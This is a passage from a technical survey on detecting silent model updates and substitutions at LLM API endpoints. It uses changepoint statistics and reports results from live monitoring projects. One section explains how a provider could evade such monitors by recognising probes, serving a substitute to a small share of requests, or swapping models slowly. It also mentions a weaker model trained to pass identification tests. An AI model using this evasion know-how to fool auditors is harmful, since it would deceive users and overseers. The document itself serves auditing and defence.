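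Chen chooses the block length $L$ by increasing it until the highest score barely changes. In three examples with correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, this gave lengths of 2, 6 and 8. The rule works because Chen standardises the scores using the shuffled records, which makes them depend on $L$. E-divisive's scores don't depend on $L$, so an analyst would instead watch the score that 5% of the shuffled logs exceed, and lengthen the blocks until it stops rising.

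Block shuffling limits how finely e-divisive can split a log. A 90-day log has 90 daily blocks, but a six-day segment has only six, so there are few distinct ways to divide them. The analyst would also have to modify the standard software, which shuffles single observations.

Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark offers a template for calibration with an open-weight model. They ran unchanged models on their own machines and compared each with itself 1,000 times. To imitate other customers' traffic, they mixed 16 test prompts with 48 random user prompts in each batch. This reproduces the effect of sharing a batch, but not a provider's daily cycle or mixed hardware.

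Leshin and colleagues extend the comparison to many endpoints. For each provider of a model, they measure how far its replies are from the pooled replies of all the other providers, then divide by the median of these distances. They expect an update that reaches providers unevenly to appear as a series of spikes, but a change that affects every provider equally would not stand out.

### Theory for dependent observations

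The simplest assumption about dependence between observations is $m$-dependence, which means that observations more than $m$ places apart are independent. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), one of several recent results on methods related to e-divisive, finds that a method can control its error rate exactly in a finite record under this assumption, but usually only approximately under more general dependence. The paper also notes that observations far enough apart are often almost independent, which supports thinning.

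Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2025), in *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation*, prove that kernel change point detection finds the correct number of changes in the limit of long records. The penalty per change has to grow with $m$. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, it must be at least

$$16\sqrt{2(8m+5)\,T\log T}+2(1+6m).$$

This bound is far too cautious for real logs. The total cost of a record of $T$ observations cannot exceed $T$, so a penalty above $T$ rules out every split. The required penalty stays above $T$ until the record has about 26,000 observations if they are independent, or about 1.2 million if $m=20$. An analyst would have to use a smaller penalty, which the guarantee does not cover.

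Ngatchou-Wandji, Elharfaoui and Harel (2025), in *Multiple change-points detection based on U-Statistics under weak dependence*, derive tests from averages over pairs of observations, which energy distance also uses. The limiting distributions include a sum of covariances like the one in the variance formula above, and ordinary shuffling removes those covariances. The tests apply to a given number of changes, so an analyst cannot use them to determine how many updates there were.

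McGonigle and Cho's method is the most practical alternative, because it comes with software and estimates the number of changes. It replaces shuffling with a bootstrap that multiplies the observations' contributions by random weights. Neighbouring observations get similar weights, so the simulated scores reflect the correlation in the record. The method can also detect a change in how successive replies are related, which might happen if a provider switched on a cache. But at a correlation of 0.7, its false alarm rate was 17.2%, above the intended 10%. By default, it compares neighbouring windows that each cover a sixth of the record, or 15 days of a 90-day log, so it could easily miss an update that lasted a day or two.

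### How one roll-out becomes many change points

A provider may roll out an update gradually by sending a growing share of requests to the new model. The distribution of replies then changes throughout the roll-out, whereas e-divisive assumes stable segments with abrupt changes between them.

Suppose the new model's share rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a record of $T$ replies, and let $\Delta$ be the energy distance between the two models' replies. For a split at $\tau$ and an end point $\kappa$, the average share is $\tau/2T$ in the first sample and $(\tau+\kappa)/2T$ in the second. The difference is $\kappa/2T$, wherever the split falls. Since energy distance grows with the square of the difference in shares, the expected score is

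$$\frac{\tau(\kappa-\tau)}{\kappa}\Big(\frac{\kappa}{2T}\Big)^2\Delta=\frac{\tau(\kappa-\tau)\,\kappa}{4T^2}\,\Delta .$$

The score is largest when the second sample runs to the end of the record and the split is in the middle. It is then $T\Delta/16$, a quarter of the score for a sudden change at the midpoint.

E-divisive then searches each half, where the share is still rising. In a segment of $L$ replies, the same calculation gives a highest expected score of

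$$\frac{L^3}{16\,T^2}\,\Delta ,$$

again for a split in the middle. Halving $L$ makes the score 8 times smaller. Splitting continues until the score falls to about $c$, the threshold for a significant change. At that point $L=(16cT^2/\Delta)^{1/3}$, so the number of segments is roughly

$$\frac{T}{L}=\Big(\frac{T\Delta}{16c}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Because e-divisive divides segments in half, the actual number lies between this value and twice it. The table is for the probe whose answers move from 50/50 to 90/10 ($\Delta\approx0.45$), on the assumption that a score must reach about 7 to be significant.

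| Replies during the roll-out | Score for the whole record | Each half | Each quarter | Each eighth | Change points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 | 1.8 | | | 1 |
| 4,000 | 113 | 14 | 1.8 | | 3 |
| 32,000 | 905 | 113 | 14 | 1.8 | 7 |

These are expected scores, so the number of change points will vary from log to log. The threshold also rises slowly as e-divisive searches more segments, so growth is slightly slower than the cube root.

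The number of changes detected in a gradual roll-out depends on how many replies are collected while it is under way. Querying the endpoint more often therefore adds changes, but including a stable year before or after the roll-out does not. OpenAI's roll-out of the flattering GPT-4o took about a day. An hourly probe would have collected only about 24 replies in that time, too few to split, so the update would have looked like a single change. If the new model's share of replies rose evenly, a log with 1,000 replies an hour and the same $\Delta$ could show about seven changes.

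### Recognising a staircase

A broad, flat peak in the score curve is an early hint that the change was gradual. The expected score for a split 40% of the way through the record is 67% of the peak after a sudden change at the midpoint, but 96% if the roll-out is linear over the whole record. With such a flat peak, the estimated date could easily be off by a tenth of the record.

A stronger check uses the distances between segments. Let $A$ be a stable segment before the steps, $B$ a stable segment after them, and $M$ a segment in between. If a share $a$ of the replies in $M$ comes from the new model, then $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(A,M)}=a\sqrt\Delta$ and $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(M,B)}=(1-a)\sqrt\Delta$, so

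$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(A,M)}+\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(M,B)}=\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(A,B)} .$$

Two unrelated updates would usually make the left side larger, by about 41% if they are equally big and their effects on the characteristic function are uncorrelated. In a gradual roll-out, the estimated shares should also rise steadily from 0 to 1 across successive segments, whereas slow server noise tends to drift back and forth.

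Two small updates in the same direction, such as two successive increases in reply length, can also come close to satisfying the equation. The individual replies may then distinguish this case from a gradual roll-out. If the old model writes about 200 words and the new one about 300, a roll-out produces a mixture of 200-word and 300-word replies, while two separate updates would produce a middle period in which replies are about 250 words long.

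If the log covers several accounts, the analyst should also segment each one separately. A provider may move whole accounts to the new model instead of splitting each account's requests between the old and new models. Each account would then show one sudden change on its own date, and the staircase would appear only in the pooled log.

If the evidence points to a roll-out, the analyst should report one transition with a start and an end instead of several updates. The time between the first and last change points underestimates the length of the roll-out, because e-divisive cannot detect the new model while its share of requests is very small, or the old model once few requests still reach it. The analyst can better estimate the start and end by plotting the new model's estimated share against the date, fitting a line, and extending it to 0 and 1. As a check, the analyst can delete the whole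 transition period and run e-divisive again, which should leave a single change point where the two stable periods meet.

Some roll-outs happen in steps. If a provider raises the new model's share from 0 to 5%, then to 25% and then to 100%, the distribution changes abruptly three times. The energy distances for these changes are 0.25%, 4% and 56% of $\Delta$, so e-divisive may find only the last step and date the update to the end of the roll-out.

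## When a provider tries to hide an update

A log can reveal a silent update only if the logged replies come from the same model that serves everyone else. A provider that wants to hide an update can deliberately break this assumption, because it chooses which model answers each request. Gradual roll-outs can also break it by accident.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes such a provider with a mixture. Let $P$ be the old model, $P'$ the new one, and $q(x)$ the probability that the provider sends prompt $x$ to the new model. Replies to $x$ then follow

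$$(1-q(x))\,P(y\mid x)+q(x)\,P'(y\mid x).$$

The provider can let $q$ depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. A log contains information about $q$ only for the prompts and the account it covers.

A provider can hide an update by continuing to answer the logged prompts with the old model. This causes e-divisive to miss the update but doesn't make false alarms more likely. A detected change point is therefore as strong evidence of a change as it would be with an honest provider, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that nothing changed.

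The documented cases involve substituted models, not efforts to deceive a monitor. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their replies, and 3 more differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers stress that a mismatch does not establish intent and that an endpoint that passes once may change later. They did not contact the resellers during the audit because that could have changed how the endpoints behaved.

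### Treating recognised probes differently

A provider that recognises likely test queries can answer them with the old model and everything else with the new one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark evasion. It breaks the assumption that replies to probes represent replies to other prompts. Since $q$ is zero for every probe, the energy distance is also zero, and collecting more replies to the probes does not help. Finding no change point in the probe log then shows only that the replies to those probes stayed the same.

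Some probes are easy for a provider to recognise, such as the letter "x" sent once an hour, because few users send that. Chauvin and colleagues sent this probe to 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. If those changes were real, the providers did not hide them from this probe. The result provides no information about changes that a provider did hide.

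Evasion also has drawbacks for the provider, which has to keep the old model running or store its replies. Chauvin and colleagues note that storing logprobs for every possible request would take far too much memory. They add that treating probes differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught doing so would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

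An analyst can use reserve probes to check whether a provider is treating the regular probes differently from other prompts. Suppose the analyst writes 100 probes, sends them all for a week, and then picks 50 at random to hold back. After a few months, the analyst sends the reserve probes again and compares the new replies with the old ones. Because the split was random, an ordinary update should affect both halves about equally. If replies to the reserve probes have changed much more than replies to the regular ones, special treatment of the regular probes is a plausible explanation. The check fails if the provider also recognises the reserve probes.

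### Serving the new model to a fraction of requests

If the provider sends randomly chosen requests to the new model, any prompt can reach it, but most replies still come from the old one. This breaks the assumption that an update changes the log as much as it changes the model. By the mixture formula, if a share $e$ of replies comes from the new model, the number of replies needed to detect the update is roughly proportional to $1/e^2$.

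Cai and colleagues tested this with the statistic from *Model Equality Testing*, which follows the same square law. They mixed replies from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with replies from 8-bit versions of the same models, using 25 prompts and a limit of 50 tokens per reply. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than chance. Under the square law, the signal at that share should be only 4% of its full strength. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the 8-bit version.

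A substitute that closely resembles the original is hard to detect, whatever share of queries it answers. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples for each version. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, and guessing would give 50%. Benchmarks did little better, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on the MMLU exam and its 8-bit version scoring 77.8%.

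The rank-based uniformity test, which ranks each reply among those of a local copy of the model, is meant to work better on prompts that look like normal use. Each trial used one reply to each of 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers varied the share of replies substituted from 0 to 1 and measured the area under the resulting power curve. A test that always detected substitution would score 1, and one that raised an alarm 5% of the time regardless of substitution would score 0.05. The table compares the rank-based test with the Model Equality Testing statistic, which also used 100 replies from the endpoint.

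| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

If power jumped from 0 to 1 at a single share, an area of 0.64 would mean the jump occurred at 36%, and an area of 0.39 would mean it occurred at 61%. Real power curves rise gradually, so these percentages are rough guides. Hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with areas of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank-based test.

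The rank-based test follows the square law too. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the substitute's replies with a rank of at most $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the original model this share is simply $r$. With a substituted share $e$, the gap between the observed ranks and uniform ones is $e\,(F(r)-r)$. The test adds up the squares of this gap, which gives

$$e^2\int_0^1 \big(F(r)-r\big)^2\,dr .$$

The researchers prove that, for small differences, the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to this quantity.

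Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report worse results for both tests in *API-TAIL*. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, adapted versions of the tests never detected the main substitutes. The researchers had raised the thresholds so that the tests would accept any honest provider, whatever temperature, word-repetition penalty or default system prompt it used.

Their own method scores how unlikely each reply is under a local copy of the advertised model. It adjusts the scores for a temperature setting that affects all the replies, then counts the replies that still score more than three standard deviations above what is expected. It flags an endpoint if the count exceeds a cutoff of 5 to 8 out of 200 replies, depending on the model and type of request. On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of replies came from a substitute model, power was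 at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and type of request.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When the developer's own platform served that release, power on longer replies never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. A silent update usually replaces a model with a close relative, so the high detection rates for unrelated models are a poor guide to how well the method would detect one.

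E-divisive does not need such lenient thresholds, because it compares an endpoint with its own past behavior. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. If a provider added a system prompt partway through a log, that would be a silent update, and e-divisive would be correct to detect it.

### When the square law is too pessimistic

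A new model that answers only a small share of requests is much easier to detect if it sometimes gives replies that the old model almost never gave. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) calls such replies tells. If the new model answers a share $e$ of the requests and produces a tell with probability $s$, the chance of at least one tell in $m$ replies is $1-(1-es)^m$. The number of replies needed to detect the new model therefore grows only as $1/e$ as $e$ shrinks.

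The researchers asked 17 commercial models for short random strings and mixed the replies of each pair. For the typical pair, reliable detection took about 64 replies when the second model's share of the mix was 5%, 32 when it was 10%, and 16 when it was 20%. Their practical test controls the false alarm rate more strictly and needs more replies. With 80 replies and a 30% share, its average power was 0.85. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, many of them closely related models, because the two models were too alike for the method.

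An analyst can get the same advantage from e-divisive by recording only whether each reply is a tell. Suppose tells never occur before the update and make up a fraction $r=es$ of replies after it. With $n$ replies on each side, the expected score is $\sqrt2\,nr^2$. The threshold from shuffled replies is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p\approx r/2$ is the fraction of tells in the whole log. The threshold is therefore roughly proportional to $r$ when $r$ is small, so the $n$ needed to detect the update is proportional to $1/r$.

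The table shows how many replies are needed both before and after the update for an 80% chance of detecting it if its date is known. The middle column is for the earlier probe, whose answers would move from 50/50 to 90/10 under the new model. In the last column, half of the new model's replies are tells.

| Share from the new model | Probe with two answers | Tells |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 53 |
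| 10% | 2,450 | 160 |
| 5% | 9,800 | 320 |
| 1% | 245,000 | 1,600 |

The analyst needs a list of the old model's usual replies to decide what counts as a tell. This list can come from an early stretch of the log, but the analyst then has to leave that stretch out of the analysis. The stretch contains no tells by definition, so including it could make e-divisive report a false change where it ends. If the old model also produces tells occasionally, the square law applies again once $e$ is small enough.

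Even when a log shows no change point, an analyst can put an upper limit on the share of replies that came from a new model. With 9,800 replies on each side of a known date, the probe with two answers would probably have revealed a share of 5% or more. This limit holds only if the new model's answers to the probe differ from the old model's by as much as the analyst assumed.

### Replacing the model slowly

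A provider can also raise the new model's share gradually over several months. This violates the assumption that abrupt changes separate stable segments, but it hides the update much less than keeping the share permanently small. As with an innocent roll-out, an even rise over the whole log cuts the highest expected score to a quarter, so the analyst needs about four times as many replies, whether the replacement takes a week or a year.

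A monitor that compares only neighbouring periods is much easier to evade. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 replies with the 24 before it. If a provider phases in a new model evenly over 90 days, the new model's share rises by 1/90 each day, so the energy distance between neighbouring days is $1/8{,}100$ of its full value. Between the first 30 days and the last 30, the average share rises by two-thirds, so the energy distance is 44% of its full value.

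The provider might instead move from the old model to the new one through a series of intermediate models. If there are ten equal steps in the same direction, the energy distance for each step is only 1% of the distance between the first and last models. In either case, e-divisive can establish that the endpoint's replies changed between the start and the end of the log, but it cannot give a meaningful date or number of updates.

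The baseline has to predate the rollout. If the log begins when the new model already answers half of the requests, the energy distance for the remaining change is only a quarter of that for the full switch. Fixed probes are especially useful here because the prompt mix in ordinary traffic can also drift over several months.

### Restricting what users can observe

A provider can make monitoring harder for everyone by removing features from its API. The analyst then can't count on collecting the same kind of data. E-divisive remains valid for the remaining data, but it may need far more replies to detect a change.

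On September 24, 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began requiring requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 output tokens. Chauvin and colleagues noticed because their probes asked for only one. OpenAI's own API continued to accept one-token requests. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended to evade monitoring.

The practical effect was small, since the yearly cost of an hourly probe would rise from $0.14 to at most about $1.72 at the prices the researchers used. The analyst can keep recording only the first token, so the old and new parts of the log should remain comparable.

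Losing control of the temperature is more serious, because border inputs lose most of their sensitivity at higher temperatures. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

Logprobs are also unavailable for some models. According to an error message quoted in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support them, although one user still received some from GPT-5.1. Providers may restrict access for reasons other than hiding an update. Cai and colleagues report that several providers limited a setting that adjusts token scores after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities.

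### The choice between probes and ordinary traffic

Fixed probes keep the mix of prompts constant, but a provider can learn to recognise them and answer them with the old model. Ordinary traffic is hard to single out because it is the traffic the provider wants to serve with the new model, though its mix of prompts can change over time.

One compromise is to draw probes from past traffic. The analyst stores a few thousand old prompts and sends a new random sample every day. With 2,000 prompts and 20 requests a day, each prompt comes up about once in 100 days. The samples all come from the same pool, so the expected prompt mix stays constant even though the prompts differ from day to day. The analyst should first remove prompts that contain private information or refer to a particular date.

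Probing with a random prompt each time takes more replies than repeating one prompt, because differences between prompts add noise. Suppose reply lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words when the analyst repeats one prompt, and the average length has a standard deviation of 150 words across prompts. With random prompts, reply lengths then have a standard deviation of about 158 words, so detecting a small change in average length takes ten times as many replies.

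*KBF* (2026) uses harmless questions designed around the limits of a model's knowledge, which an auditor can replace with new ones. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. However, it compares a reseller with an official API that is still available. An analyst looking for a silent update usually cannot query the old model, so new questions have no baseline. Drawing questions from a fixed pool avoids this problem.

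A provider may still recognise the probes with either approach. Their timing may look unusual, or they may lack the follow-up questions that people normally ask. The paper on the rank-based test uses realistic prompts for this reason, but it does not test the method against a provider that knows about it.

Users could also pool their logs. If a provider moves whole accounts to the new model and has moved 10% of them, one account has a 90% chance of showing no change. The chance that 20 randomly chosen accounts all show no change is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and for 50 accounts it is 0.5%. Pooling also lets each user send fewer probes. But users with different habits will join and leave, which changes the prompt mix again. It is safer to analyse each account separately, with a correction for the number of tests, or to have every account draw from the same pool of prompts. Pooling seems untested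 for this purpose.

### What outputs cannot show, and what verified inference could add

No test of outputs can rule out an update that leaves the logged replies unchanged. The provider may have changed the model only for other prompts or users, or replaced it with one that imitates the old one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass tests designed to identify a stronger one. Cai and colleagues reviewed the available methods and concluded that no method based on software alone reliably catches a provider determined to hide a change.

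Another approach is verified inference, in which the provider supplies evidence of which trained model it ran to produce a reply. All the methods below therefore need the provider's cooperation.

zkLLM uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters and is about 200 kilobytes in size. That is too expensive for a busy chat service, though it might be practical for an occasional check. TOPLOC greatly reduces the cost by using locality-sensitive hashes, short codes that stay similar when the underlying numbers differ only slightly, as they do under server noise.

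In another design, the provider commits to a record of every reply before an auditor chooses which ones to check. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the record describes features of the model's internal activity. A provider cannot reserve the old model for checked replies if it does not know which ones the auditor will pick. If 10% of the replies come from a substitute, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one. The paper does not claim that the design is cryptographically secure. Each check also has a 1% false alarm rate, so if the checks are independent, an honest provider has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 checks.

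Trusted hardware runs the model in a sealed part of a chip that the provider cannot secretly alter. The chip can sign a statement that identifies the software and weights inside. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100. With one request at a time, the chip produced 15% fewer tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, it produced 3% fewer, but the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

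If every reply came with such a statement, a log could show the date of an update without e-divisive. The statement would also have to cover the system prompt, because otherwise a provider could change the prompt without changing the signed weights or software.

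## From a detected change point to a claim about an update

A detected change point is evidence that the distribution of the logged replies changed around a certain time. To claim that the provider updated its model, an analyst has to rule out other causes and, if possible, find a record of the update from the provider.

### Why the number of change points differs from the number of updates

One update can produce several change points. If the provider reverts the update, the log contains two, and a gradual roll-out can appear as a series of small steps. If a provider changes several endpoints at once, each endpoint's log contains a change point. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found with logprobs, two on free endpoints also appeared on the paid versions, so the 37 probably reflect at most 35 separate events.

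Separate updates can also appear as a single change point. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday and began restoring the previous model on Monday. A log of daily averages would have at most one observation between the two changes, so e-divisive would report only one.

An edited system prompt, new hardware, or a new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) can cause a change point even when the weights stay the same. A new tokenizer probably explains why an endpoint at the provider Chutes began to return different tokens with unchanged probabilities.

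Change points can far outnumber updates. In November 2025, the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change in almost every batch from DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint, but the company is very unlikely to have updated the model that often. The researchers note that providers may spread requests over mixed hardware, which makes it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable". The true number of updates could therefore be higher or lower than the number of change points.

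### Checking the change in the log

The analyst should first work out how precise the change point's estimated date is. For an hourly probe, the rule of thumb from Boniece and colleagues gives a typical error of about four hours for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and about four days for a shift of 0.1.

Resampling gives a range for the position of the change in a particular log. The analyst draws replies at random, with replacement, separately from the segments before and after the change, joins them into a new log with the change in the same position, and repeats the search. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimated positions is an approximate 95% range. If neighbouring replies are correlated, the analyst should draw blocks of consecutive replies instead.

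The range also has to cover any gaps in the log and the time it takes to collect one observation. Leshin and colleagues typically collected a batch of 800 replies within ten minutes, but a batch could take several hours when a provider was slow or limited the rate of requests.

Because e-divisive picks the date where the two sides differ most, estimating the size of the change from the same replies tends to exaggerate it. An analyst can avoid this by running e-divisive on only the odd-numbered replies, then comparing the even-numbered replies from before and after the estimated date. If the replies are independent, this comparison is an ordinary two-sample test with a valid p-value. This is especially useful for the second and later change points, whose original p-values are only approximate. The drawback is that each step uses only half of the data.

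The analyst can next check whether the change lasted by sending the same prompts again and comparing the new replies with the segments before and after the change. If they resemble the earlier segment, the provider may have fixed a fault, ended a trial or withdrawn an update. A short-lived change can still be real, as Grok's 16-hour incident in July 2025 was, but the analyst should describe it as temporary.

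Comparing the two segments prompt by prompt can help identify the cause of the change. If the replies to every prompt changed, plausible causes are new weights, lower precision or different serving software. A change only in replies to political questions suggests a new system prompt or filter, and a change only in the length of long replies suggests a new output limit.

These clues can mislead. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on code also changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. An instruction to be brief would affect the replies to almost every prompt. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing replies alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added tools, added retrieval (looking up documents before answering) or other changes to the serving system.

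Next, a control series can show whether a change in the prompt mix explains the result. The analyst can segment the prompts themselves or replay them through a fixed model. The analyst should also check their own software for changes. For example, the *Changelog* (2026) of Together AI, a model host, reports that the developer software it released on October 22, 2026, sends chat requests to a different server address by default. A gateway such as OpenRouter can also pass a request to another provider if the first is unavailable. *KBF* fixed the provider and switched off this fallback when recording its reference replies.

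### Comparing endpoints that serve the same model

When several providers host the same open-weight model, an analyst can send all of them the same probes. If the replies change at only one provider, the cause is probably at that provider. If they change at every provider on the same day, the cause is probably something the endpoints share, such as the analyst's software or the gateway.

Fewer comparisons are possible for closed models. Between June and December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues flagged one change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service and none in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's own API. That would suggest the change came from Azure, but only if both endpoints were supposed to serve the same version.

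Other endpoints can also help identify what a provider now serves. In late November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared several providers of Kimi K2 and found that each provider's replies were closest to other replies from the same provider. An analyst who suspects a specific successor model can collect replies from it and check whether they match the segment after the change.

Border inputs carry some of the same information. Chauvin and colleagues found that if a prompt is a border input at one provider, its odds of being one at another provider of the same model are 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. For endpoints that serve different models, the ratio is 1.07. If an endpoint suddenly stopped sharing border inputs with other hosts of its model, that would be weak evidence that its model had been swapped.

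A difference between two providers is not evidence that either has changed. Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* distinguishes stability (consistent behaviour over time) from fidelity (agreement with the version served by the model's maker). An endpoint can be stable and still differ from the maker's version. E-divisive tests stability, while *KBF* tests fidelity.

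### Changelogs and metadata

A changelog entry near the estimated date is good evidence only if it concerns the same model. In January 2026, Together AI published entries on six different dates. A random date that month would fall within one day of an entry about half the time (16 of 31 days). Only one entry mentions Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and a random date would fall within one day of that entry about 10% of the time.

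A missing entry is weak evidence that nothing happened, because many providers do not announce changes to hardware, serving software or system prompts.

Some providers also attach metadata to their replies, such as the system_fingerprint field in OpenAI's API, which the company describes as identifying the configuration that handled the request. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 readings of this field for six OpenAI model names between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They kept the prompt, settings and account constant.

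Each model name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and no single value made up more than 18.8% of a name's readings. This was true even of names that include a release date, which developers commonly treat as fixed. A new value is therefore poor evidence of an update. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API omits it.

The full set of values may still help identify which version a general name points to. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the version dated August 2024 and none with the May or November versions. This matches OpenAI's documentation, in which the general name pointed to the August version. If OpenAI had redirected the name to another version, the set of values would probably have changed on that date.

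### Asking the provider

A provider can check its records more easily if the analyst asks a specific question. The analyst should give the endpoint, the range of dates and a few prompts whose replies changed, then ask separately about weights, precision, serving software, system prompt and hardware. A provider asked only whether it updated the model could truthfully answer no if it had changed something other than the weights.

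In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about changes they had detected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Neither company confirmed or denied a particular change, so these answers don't settle whether the alarms were correct.

### What live monitoring has found

The largest survey used logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million replies. Each hour, they compared two neighbouring windows of 24 replies by the average absolute change in the tokens' mean logprobs. They flagged a change if this number was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

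A change of 1 in a logprob multiplies or divides the token's probability by about 2.7, so the rule filters out most subtle changes. It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
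| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 0.86 | 42.8 |

A host can change how it runs a model even when the weights are public, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but open-weight models also seem to change more often. OpenAI, Azure and xAI, which mainly serve closed models, account for 26% of the monitoring time but only three of the changes.

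At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes. If changes occur independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%, so OpenAI's endpoints were probably more stable than average. But this measure detects only large changes in the reply to a single prompt, and smaller updates could have gone unnoticed.

In their second survey, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 endpoints over 23 days. For each endpoint, they first collected 50 replies to each of up to five border inputs, then three new replies per input every day. They measured change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. An endpoint counted as changed if its average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this criterion.

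The rule guards against brief noise but probably misses real changes. If an update only breaks ties, so that a border input with two equally likely answers now always gives one of them, the distance is exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. A change in the first or last four days could not qualify.

Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob survey. The two surveys used different endpoints, dates and rules, so the higher rate does not show that providers started making changes more often.

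The third project, the Stability Monitor of Leshin and colleagues, typically collects a new batch of replies every few hours. In one month, DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint set off alarms almost constantly, while Moonshot's own endpoint set off none. For long periods, Leshin and colleagues suggest dividing the number of alarms by the number of batches. That share is more informative than a list of alarm dates for an endpoint like DeepInfra's.

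Both groups have continued their work. Project VAIL, which built Stability Monitor, publishes its results on a public website, Stability Arena. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that monitoring is continuing and that a website with live results is in progress.

### Two confirmed cases

One of the eight changes detected with border inputs directly matches a public record. On January 29, 2026, Together AI announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many parameters. This change is large enough to explain the different replies.

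It is debatable whether this was a silent update. Together AI announced the redirect publicly and described the new model as having "compatible behavior". Chauvin calls the new model entirely different and describes the redirect as silent, "though with a public announcement". Anyone who did not read the changelog could keep using the old name without knowing that another model was answering.

The company's policy shows why the two sides might disagree. Together AI's *Deprecations* allows automatic redirects to upgrades within the same model lineage after three days' notice. It rules out redirects to models with materially different capabilities or costs because a silent redirect would be misleading.

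Even a detailed changelog can leave gaps. Together AI withdrew the Ministral model from its standard service on February 25, 2026, but its list of active redirects still includes the one from Mistral-7B to Ministral. A log of replies that continued past that date could show whether they changed again.

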